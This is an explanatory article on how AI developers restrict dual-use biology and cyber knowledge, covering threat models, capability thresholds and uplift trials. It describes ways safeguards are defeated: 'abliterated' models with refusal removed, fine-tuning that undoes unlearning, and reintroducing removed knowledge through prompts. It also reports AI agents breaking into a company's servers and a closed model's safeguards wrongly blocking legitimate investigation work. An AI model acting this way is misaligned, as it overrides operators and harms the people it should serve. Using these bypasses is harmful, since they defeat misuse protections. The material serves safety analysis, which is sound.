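# Restricting Dual-Use Knowledge in AI Models: Threat Models, Legitimate Need, and Open versus Closed Weights

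## What dual-use knowledge is and where an AI model can restrict it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a great deal of biology and computer science from their training text. Some of that knowledge is useful both for protecting people and for harming them. Suppose two users ask a model, in the same words, how a certain virus evades the human immune system. One is designing a vaccine and needs to know what it must overcome, while the other wants to start an outbreak. The developer can't tell from the question which user is which, so the model must either help both or refuse both.

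The two users need the same facts. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, point out that a scientist defending a population against a biological weapon and a person making one both have to understand how the microbe causes disease, gets past the immune system and spreads. In computer security, a person who knows where a program is weak can likewise repair it or break into it. If a developer has no way to give different users different access, it faces what Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call an "all-or-nothing choice". It can offer the capability to everyone and accept some misuse, or withhold it from everyone and lose beneficial uses such as vaccine development.

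### Dual use and information hazards

Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that serves legitimate work but that someone could also use to cause serious harm. According to one contributor to *Limits of Dual Use*, a 2018 discussion in Issues in Science and Technology, before 2001 people mostly applied "dual use" to technology with both civilian and military purposes, often in export control agreements. After 2001, the term gained a second sense, covering both benign and malign purposes. These distinctions differ because a military use can be beneficial and a non-military use can be harmful. A drug that treats post-traumatic stress in soldiers is military and beneficial. An extremely lethal virus makes a poor military weapon because nobody can control it after release, but that might not deter an apocalyptic cult. The debate about AI models mostly concerns the second sense.

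An accident in Australia prompted the shift. Scientists there were trying to engineer an infectious contraceptive for mice, which periodically overrun parts of the country, and instead produced a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated animals. When they published the result in 2001, readers worried that a similar change might let smallpox overcome its vaccine. Miller and Selgelid use the case to explain what they call the dual-use dilemma, in which the same research can do both good and harm, so a researcher or government deciding its fate has reasons both to pursue it and to stop it. The researcher typically intends only good, and the harm comes from what they call secondary users, who use the results for a purpose the researcher never had.

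An AI developer is in roughly the same position as the Australian team, except that the team had found something new, while much of the information a model gives its users is already in print. A philosophical article, *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, defines the dual-use problem broadly enough to cover both cases. Under its definition, the problem can arise from a project that is likely to create new scientific knowledge or from one that is likely to spread existing knowledge more widely.

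The concept of an information hazard helps explain why spreading old knowledge can matter. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Of the many types he describes, three bear on AI models. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already public. Attention hazards are part of the reply to the common objection that restricting a model is pointless because everything it knows is already on the internet. Someone who wants to do harm must search among a vast number of possible methods, most of them bad, and a model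 that sorts the literature could shorten that search without revealing anything secret.

Restriction can itself create an attention hazard. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about models, noting that a model's refusal to provide one chemical recipe may show a malicious user which recipes are worth pursuing.

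Bostrom's paper catalogues information hazards ranging from film spoilers to bomb designs, and he expressly leaves aside how their harms compare with the benefits of information. Calling something an information hazard therefore does not settle whether a developer should restrict it. In biology the benefits are very large. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, a set of 542 questions for testing what models refuse, note that only a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of biomedical research articles deals with matters such as obtaining dangerous pathogens or making them capable of causing a pandemic. That fraction is an expert judgement rather than a count, and they describe the boundary of the high-risk region as a gradient. But if they are even roughly right, a developer who blocks "biology" or "virology" as a whole is blocking mostly harmless science. *BioTIER* also reports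 that some models freely give out high-risk information and others refuse ordinary scientific questions.

### How a model learns and how it comes to withhold

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining. The developer has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text (a "token") in an enormous body of text, and slightly adjusts the model's weights after each attempt. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine what the model produces. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, and those models are small by commercial standards. A developer cannot simply find and delete what a model has learned about a virus, because that knowledge is spread across weights that also serve other purposes.

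After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of the behaviour that users should see, and the model also learns to refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen body of data. Developers do it during post-training, companies do it to adapt a model to their own documents, and an attacker who holds the weights can do it to reverse what the developer did. O'Brien and colleagues quote a study by Jain and colleagues (2023), which found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little more fine-tuning can bring the hidden capability back. A model that refuses a question may therefore appear to lack the answer while still containing it.

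Most people never handle a model directly. They type into an app or a website, which sends their words to computers that the developer or a partner company runs. The provider can surround the model with other safeguards there: a classifier, which is a separate program that scores requests and answers for danger, as well as records of what each account has asked and checks on who the account holder is. A model that people can reach only through such a service is a closed model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify. (Open-weight is not the same as open-source, which refers to the program code.)

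In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares an AI model to a helper. Some companies control your dealings with the helper, and others let you take it home and do what you want with it. The report describes how Anthropic, which keeps its Claude models closed, found accounts using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the users had run a model on their own hardware, there would have been no accounts to find. The report also describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for public download. Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models,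 but their safeguards misclassified this legitimate work as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models for help.

### Four places to put a restriction

A developer can restrict knowledge at four points: in the training data, in the finished weights, in the model's trained behaviour, or in the service around the model. The first three all affect the weights but have different aims. Data filtering is meant to keep the model from learning the knowledge, unlearning is meant to remove it afterwards, and refusal training leaves it in place but teaches the model not to share it.

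| Where the restriction sits | Typical method | Can it treat two users differently? | What is left when a stranger holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filtering out hazardous text before pretraining | Only if the developer trains separate models | Most of it; the stranger has to teach the model the missing knowledge or supply it |
| Weights | Unlearning after pretraining | Only if the developer serves separate versions | Often little; modest fine-tuning can restore the knowledge |
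| Trained behaviour | Learned refusal | Only on the user's own word | Very little; the knowledge is intact and the refusal is removable |
| Service | Classifiers, account monitoring, identity checks | Yes | Nothing; the stranger runs the model without the service |

The bottom row needs no experiment, since a downloaded model runs without the developer's servers. For learned refusal, some of the evidence comes from models that people have already modified. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, a copy from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse. Garraghan sells defences against such tampering, and "every" may be too strong, but a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models.

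Attempts to remove knowledge from finished weights have mostly disappointed so far, although the approach sounds more durable than refusal. O'Brien and colleagues tested a method called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text. It worked well against ordinary questioning, but the protection was quickly lost when they fine-tuned the model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no special connection to biological threats. A company that adapted such a model to its own paperwork could therefore destroy the safeguard without knowing it was there. Models that had never seen the hazardous text showed no such change after the same fine-tuning, and they resisted far longer when the researchers deliberately trained them on biological material. The table has "most of it" rather than "all of it" because Roland and colleagues expect that someone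 with substantially more data or computing power than their tests allowed could partly restore the missing capability even in a filtered model.

The table shows a trade-off. The restriction that best survives once others have the weights is also the least selective, because a model that never learned some piece of virology cannot offer it to a vaccine designer either. Only controls in the service can reliably distinguish between users, for instance through trusted access, in which a provider gives verified users capabilities that it withholds from the public. Those controls do not carry over to an open-weight release. The developer of a closed model can therefore keep the knowledge in the weights, decide which users may access it, and change that decision later. The developer of an open-weight model has to settle most of this before release, for all users at once, and cannot recall the copies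 afterwards.

The upper rows still matter for closed models. Classifiers stop many attempts to trick a model into answering, but O'Brien and colleagues think they are unlikely to stop every one, and a model that lacks the knowledge can reveal less when they fail.

### Stored knowledge and supplied information

So far "what the model knows" has meant what its weights store. Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind also count what a user puts into the conversation and what the model can retrieve from elsewhere, for example through a search engine. Unlearning and data filtering affect only stored knowledge, so a user can put the missing piece back by describing it. The group calls this "ununlearning".

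In their example, a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. To stop the model from reasoning about tigers, the developer removes that concept perfectly. The model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them for cats and zebras, so a user can restore the concept by writing that a "tiger" is a big striped cat. They argue that better unlearning would not help, because the best possible result is a model that was never trained on tigers, and the same sentence would teach that model the concept too. They conclude that developers must also filter the model's inputs and outputs.

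The argument is sound within its scope, but it rests on illustrations rather than measurements, and the tiger is a favourable case because its definition is short and the user already knows it. Much hazardous knowledge in biology is more like the results of a long series of experiments, which nobody can work out from general principles in a sentence. A user who lacks this knowledge has to find it somewhere before giving it to the model.

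O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their own models on them. In the closed-book version a model saw only the question, and in the open-book version it also saw the abstract containing the answer. Models trained on filtered data lacked the facts but did well on the open-book version because they could still find them in the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filtering made the models fail even when they had the abstract. But no combination of defences held up when the researchers fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstract.

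How worrying this is depends on what the open-book test measures. The researchers asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand, so a correct answer shows that the model can pick a fact out of a paragraph, but not that it could help someone do more with a stack of papers than they could alone. O'Brien and colleagues note that where a search tool can find the hazardous material, a human could use the same tool directly, and the model probably adds little. That seems right for a reader who knows what to look for and can follow a technical paper. It is less convincing for a novice, who may have trouble with both, and the test does not show how much the model would help them.

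The gap between stored and supplied knowledge can even be useful for a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without the hazardous material, keep that material in a separate database, and connect it only for trusted users. The vaccine designer would then get an answer that an anonymous stranger would not. The developer of an open-weight model can filter the training data just as thoroughly, but cannot control which documents a downloader later connects to the model.

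## Specifying who might misuse the model and what they lack

Whether any of these restrictions is worth its drawbacks depends on whom it has to stop. Training a model to refuse may deter someone who gives up after two tries, but it won't stop an engineer who downloads the weights and trains the refusal away. Before choosing a restriction, a developer needs a threat model, meaning an explicit account of who might misuse the AI model, what they lack, and what harm would follow if the AI model supplied it.

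A usable threat model specifies who the actor is, what they intend, what skill and resources they already have, what they still lack, how much harm they would cause if they succeeded, and how they would get access to the model. "Terrorists could use AI to make a biological weapon" is too vague to be a threat model because a developer can't tell from it what to restrict.

Suppose the threat model describes a chemistry graduate who works alone, wants to kill people, and has some savings and a rented room. This person can follow a written procedure but can't tell why it has failed, might kill dozens if the procedure worked, and would use an ordinary paid account. For this person, help with diagnosing failures matters more than the procedure itself, and the developer might catch them by monitoring accounts. If the graduate would use a downloaded model instead, account monitoring is useless and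 the developer needs a different safeguard.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the conditions a danger must meet to receive the company's closest attention. OpenAI must be able to trace a plausible path from the model to the harm and measure the capability involved. The harm must be severe, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it must be immediate or have no feasible remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that the actor could not have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. Applying this last condition requires naming an actor. A state laboratory could make some weapons in 2021 that a lone graduate could not, so the same help from a model may be net new for the graduate but not for the laboratory.

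It is easy to overlook how a misuser gets access to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic itself disclosed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with the models and give feedback. Outside vendors vetted the roughly 50,000 people with this access, and Anthropic admitted that many of those vendors could not have screened out "even CB-1 threat actors", its name for people with only a basic technical background. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's survey of misuse it had disrupted, describes extortionists who stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the account holder's identity would not have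 helped, since the account belonged to a real customer.

### Three actors and what each one lacks

A novice from the general public lacks almost all the knowledge, skill and materials that misuse requires. In biology, missing facts may be the smallest gap, since many of them are already published. A novice also has to choose a workable method, get the materials, do the physical work and notice when something has gone wrong. A model can help with choosing a method and noticing problems, but it can't provide manual skill, and a novice will struggle to spot its mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes testers who found that some of the model's figures were guesses and that some of its calculations were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while the others carried them forward. These errors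 offer some protection for now, but that protection will weaken as models make fewer of them.

Almost any restriction has some effect on a novice. On a closed model, a refusal or a classifier may be enough, because the novice doesn't know the field well enough to get the same help through innocent-looking questions. Data filtering also works because the novice can't easily supply what the model never learned. The exception is learned refusal in an open-weight model, since a novice can download a copy from which someone else has already removed it.

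Computer attacks require much less hands-on work from a novice, because a model acting as an agent can run the commands itself. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys, several profit-seeking individuals and a state espionage operator. Each sustained a campaign against several victims that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. Attackers like these lack skilled labour, which the model supplies directly, so the developer has to restrict what the model does as well as what it explains.

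The trained individual is a harder case. A microbiologist with access to a laboratory already has the textbook knowledge and practical skill. They may lack time, expertise in a neighbouring field, or a colleague they can safely consult about a secret project. Troubleshooting and advice on which approach is likely to fail would help them most.

An exercise in the Mythos 5.1 system card gives some idea of how far a model can make up for missing specialist knowledge. Five teams, made up of PhD-level biologists and people skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every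 measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how much it contributed, and the teams produced only written plans. Still, the results suggest that a biologist can now work outside their own field with less help from other people.

Refusing basic facts does nothing to stop a specialist who intends misuse. Classifiers are also less reliable here, because a specialist can phrase a request as ordinary research, and the same request from someone else often would be. Identity checks may even help the specialist if the credentials are genuine. Monitoring an account over weeks is more likely to detect misuse, since a pattern of requests can reveal more than any single one. Data filtering removes useful detail from the model, but a specialist can find the relevant papers and give them to it.

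A well-resourced group already has money, equipment and trained staff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. Such a group might still lack one of the few hundred people in the world who know how to design a new kind of weapon, or it might be short of engineers. Anthropic's survey of misuse includes a group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles and used Claude in place of software engineers, giving several copies of the model separate roles. The group hid its purpose and split the work across many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. After a test firing apparently failed, the group returned within hours to ask Claude why.

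Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that didn't depend on Claude. Another group, based in China, was developing software to plan attacks on air defences and ran a model on its own network alongside Claude. Safeguards in the service can slow and expose the work of groups like these, but they probably can't prevent it. Filtering an open-weight model's training data may only add to such a group's costs, because it can afford to teach the model what is missing. The group might also try to steal a closed model's weights, so the developer's computer security matters as much as any restriction on the model's answers.

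### How OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic both tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, and each of their biological thresholds summarizes a threat model. OpenAI's two levels are High and Critical, and Anthropic's are CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for chemical and biological.

| Threshold | Who the actor is | What the model would supply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A "novice", meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats |
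| OpenAI, Critical | "An expert", or nobody at all | Help in developing "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completion of the whole engineering process without human intervention |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Significant help in making or obtaining, and then using, known weapons with catastrophic potential |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | "A well-resourced team" | A substitute for the "scarce human expertise" that novel weapons require |

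The novice in these definitions has a technical education, so a model that would be useless to most of the public could still cross the lower threshold. Trained individuals fit the definitions less clearly. On a strict reading, a model that helped a working microbiologist make a known weapon, but didn't help anyone less skilled, would cross neither of Anthropic's thresholds. Safeguards aimed at novices would still apply to the microbiologist, but they wouldn't have been designed for someone with that much skill.

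OpenAI measures help against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's CB-2 wording refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model can therefore cross a threshold even if a rival's model already offers the same help. Fixed baselines keep the thresholds from rising every time another company releases a model, but crossing a threshold doesn't show how much danger a particular release adds.

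Anthropic has changed how it defines the stronger actor. According to its policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), it added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". In May 2026 it revised the novel-weapons threshold to better match the threat it was worried about. The current wording describes a team, state-backed or not, that would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist.

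OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds do not specify who might misuse a model. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes the company's practices in relation to new laws, includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" in its definition of cyber risk.

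Some evidence supports leaving skill out of the cyber thresholds. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score out of 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model could contribute and the likely damage. The user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The users' requests were more informative. The 54 accounts that used the model to move between computers inside a network they had broken into averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. The scores don't measure actual losses, Claude itself graded the users' skill, and the sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and knew enough about to analyse, so it omits skilled attackers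 who avoided detection.

Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It does the same for Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same weights but stricter safeguards for general use. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that a model passes CB-1, so it applies the protections as a precaution. It ruled out CB-2 partly because the model lacks new ideas, has poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that take real expertise to catch. The expert opinions behind this classification varied widely. On a scale from 0 to 4, two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it 0. Despite ruling out CB-2, Anthropic chose to restrict some dual-use research biology. In July 2026 it gave Claude Opus 5 the same classification. It judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people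 who otherwise couldn't develop chemical or biological weapons.

OpenAI's earlier worry was biology. Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High and was concerned about "novice uplift". Its models have moved further up the scale in cybersecurity. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, and that it could not rule out Critical for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level. When a model reaches that level, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was already rewriting that text because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, so the definitions in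 the table may soon change.

### Working out which actor adds more harm

Thresholds tell a developer when to worry about an actor, but not how much each actor contributes to the total danger. A simple formula helps with this:

Added expected harm per year = the sum, over all actor groups, of (attempts per year × increase in the chance of success × harm per success)

The numbers below are invented, and the expert is someone who could already make a serious attempt without a model.

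| Group | Attempts a year | Chance of success without the model | Chance of success with the model | Added successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 | 0.001% | 0.1% | About 0.01 |
| Experts | 1 | 5% | 8% | 0.03 |
| Novices with a more capable model | 10 | 0.001% | 1% | About 0.1 |

In the first row, the model makes each novice a hundred times more likely to succeed and raises the expert's chance by little more than half. The single expert still adds three times as many successes as the ten novices combined, because the expert's chance rises by 3 percentage points and each novice's by only a tenth of a point. If a better model raises each novice's chance to 1%, the ten novices add about 0.1 successes and become the priority. With these figures, the two groups add the same number of successes when a novice's chance reaches about 0.3%.

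This assumes that every success does the same harm. If an expert's weapon would kill ten times as many people as a novice's, the expert is the greater danger even in the last case, since 0.03 × 10 is more than 0.1. The formula also keeps the number of attempts fixed, but people who would otherwise never have tried may do so if a model can help them. Ten extra novices with a 0.1% chance each would add 0.01 successes, doubling the novices' contribution in the first row.

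The same arithmetic can be used to compare restrictions. Suppose that a classifier prevents 90% of the added novice successes but only 10% of the added expert ones, and that all successes are equally harmful. It removes about 30% of the added harm with the less capable model and about 70% with the more capable one. The classifier blocks the same share of each group in both cases, but novices account for more of the added harm with the more capable model.

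Nobody knows the real values, because attempts are rare and secret, and trials that measure how much a model helps people usually cover only part of what an attacker would have to do. The formula still helps identify which uncertainty matters. In this example, a developer who can't tell whether novices have a 0.1% or a 1% chance doesn't yet know whom to guard against.

### What a wrong threat model leads to

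A developer who assumes that attackers mainly lack facts will restrict facts. The model might then refuse to explain how a well-known pathogen causes disease, which any medical student can look up, but help someone work out why their laboratory procedure keeps failing. That help could be much more valuable to a person who already has the textbook, even though the request may not mention anything dangerous. Anthropic tested a similar case by asking some of its own scientifically trained fellows to plan an attack with Mythos 5.1. The model contributed a great deal to the overall design, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible because of gaps in the practical steps, where further help would have mattered most.

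The opposite mistake is to withhold knowledge from specialists to stop novices who could not have used it. If a piece of advanced virology is useful only to someone with a laboratory and years of training, withholding it does little to stop novices and mostly affects vaccine researchers. Withholding it may still be right if the developer is worried about a hostile specialist, but the developer should then be able to say so and explain why the expected reduction in harm justifies the lost research.

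A wrong threat model can also misdirect monitoring. If investigators assume that only highly skilled people are dangerous, they may overlook an unskilled user whose agent is moving through a hospital's network. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second, partly because less skilled users had begun asking for help during live attacks. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

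### Whether to plan around novices or experts

One reason to plan around novices is that far more people have a basic technical education than have worked with dangerous pathogens, so even a small increase in each person's chance of success could add up. Experts can do much without a model, and developers' current restrictions work best on people who can't get around them. Novices may also be less helpless than they seem. Many biosecurity experts have been reassured by the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up through laboratory work and find hard to write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that this reassurance is misplaced, citing among other examples a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

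That case shows that a determined person can sometimes teach themselves difficult practical work. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because people who tried and failed rarely become case studies. Making an explosive also takes different skills from growing a virus. Still, anyone who treats tacit knowledge as the main barrier should explain why it would stop the next such person, who could describe each failure to a model and ask what to do.

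Those who would plan around experts argue that an expert needs help with one or two steps rather than all of them, and that novel weapons could be far worse than known ones. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns events at least as damaging as COVID-19. Recent cases also suggest that capable groups are already trying. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the company's findings before publication and saw in them "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they can't show how common such groups are compared with amateurs, but they make it hard to argue that experts have no use for a model.

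Anthropic directed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons, because tests showed that those models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. As its models have improved, it has begun restricting a wider range of biology on the most capable ones. Legitimate specialists also work in this wider range, so each step towards stopping experts blocks more legitimate research than the one before.

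The developer of a closed model can plan for different kinds of misuser because it can treat users differently. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, and a well-resourced group can probably remove any restrictions built into the model, so it makes sense to judge those restrictions mainly by how much they hinder novices and lone specialists. If the developer is mainly worried about well-resourced groups, it has to consider whether to release the weights at all.

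## Measuring how much a model helps novices and experts

Developers can come closer to measuring the increase in a person's chance of success than any other number in that formula. Researchers call this increase uplift and measure it with something like a drug trial. They recruit people, randomly choose who may use an AI model, give everyone the same task and compare how many succeed with and without it.

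### How an uplift study works

The participants in a trial represent one of the actors in a threat model. A trial with undergraduates can show how much a model helps people with some technical education, but the same model might help a working virologist much more or much less.

The comparison group can usually use the ordinary internet, since a would-be misuser has it too. The Mythos 5.1 crop disease exercise had no comparison group, so it doesn't count as an uplift study. Researchers must also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A trial with safeguards on measures the help an ordinary user gets, while a trial without them measures how much the model could help someone who had got past them.

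The researchers then have to define success. The easiest way is to ask participants for written answers or a plan and have experts mark them. A plan shows whether someone can find the right information and put it in order, but not whether they would notice that their cells were contaminated, and a marker may overlook a wrong quantity that would ruin the experiment. A laboratory trial catches both problems, because the cells either survive or die. But it takes weeks and a lot of equipment, and the researchers have to replace anything dangerous with a harmless substitute, which may be easier or harder to work with than the original.

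### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Earlier laboratory studies of uplift were rare, and most were very small or short. For a much larger one, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most studied science or engineering, so they are closer to the people with "basic technical backgrounds" in Anthropic's lower threshold than to the general public.

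The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with a four-hour session each weekday. Participants worked alone, using only harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. For each task they received a goal but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked.

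After four hours of training in how to use language models, participants were randomly split into two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had search engines, videos, textbooks and old forum posts, but couldn't use chatbots or message anyone for help. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

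The researchers' main measure, chosen before the trial began, was completion of the three middle tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four participants with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without (6.6%).

| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with models as well | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
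| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three middle tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

A ratio of 1 means the models made no difference, and the interval gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. Every interval in the table includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant.

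The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells, where the group with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. However, Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so a single result like this could be due to chance.

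The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a group that is ahead at one step of a task is likely to be ahead at the next. Still, it suggests that the models helped people get started and get further, even if few finished.

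The chat records give some idea of why the models didn't help more. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got the exact sequences and supplies needed to assemble DNA wrong. People with models placed their first order for materials sooner, but they were no quicker to order the correct ones. About 40% of them never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

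### What the null result can and cannot exclude

A trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the three tasks, while experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Only nine people finished, and with so few successes, a couple of participants' luck can change the result. The researchers calculated afterwards that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if they had tripled them.

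The interval for the difference between the groups runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. The trial is strong evidence against the 21-point gain that the researchers had planned for, at least for similar people using mid-2025 models. It doesn't exclude a gain of 5 points, and no trial with 153 people could detect a rise of 0.1 percentage points, the figure in the previous section's invented example.

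Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to an AI model multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On this analysis, there is about an 85% probability that the models help at all, and an average effect much above 2.6 times is unlikely.

The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. It also uses results from each task to inform the estimates for the others. For the three middle tasks together, it gives a ratio of 1.32, compared with a raw figure of 0.79. Sharing information across tasks is reasonable if AI models help about equally with every task. It is less convincing if they help with cells but mislead people about DNA, as the chat records suggest.

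The participants' task was easier than a real misuser's in some ways and harder in others. They didn't have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or join the steps into one project, all of which would make a misuser less likely to succeed. But they had only eight weeks and weren't allowed to study at home, while someone with a serious purpose could take a year. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, partly because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

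### Larger gains in written and computer tasks

Novices gain much more when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using AI models and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, attempted the long computing tasks, usually one each, under one of these two conditions.

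The novices did better with models on seven of the eight sets. Their average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus research, novices scored 0.277 with models and 0.051 without, while experts using the internet scored 0.222.

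The exception was a long virology task on which novices scored 0.534 with models and 0.582 without. Everyone attempting it had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues think this is why the models gave no advantage. If so, much of the models' benefit on other tasks came from helping novices find the right source. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task.

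Both of these trials offered participants OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain why one found a large effect and the other did not. The likelier explanation is that answering a question about a failed experiment is easier than fixing the experiment. The participants also differed, and only ten people did the written tasks, so that study is better evidence about the questions than about novices in general.

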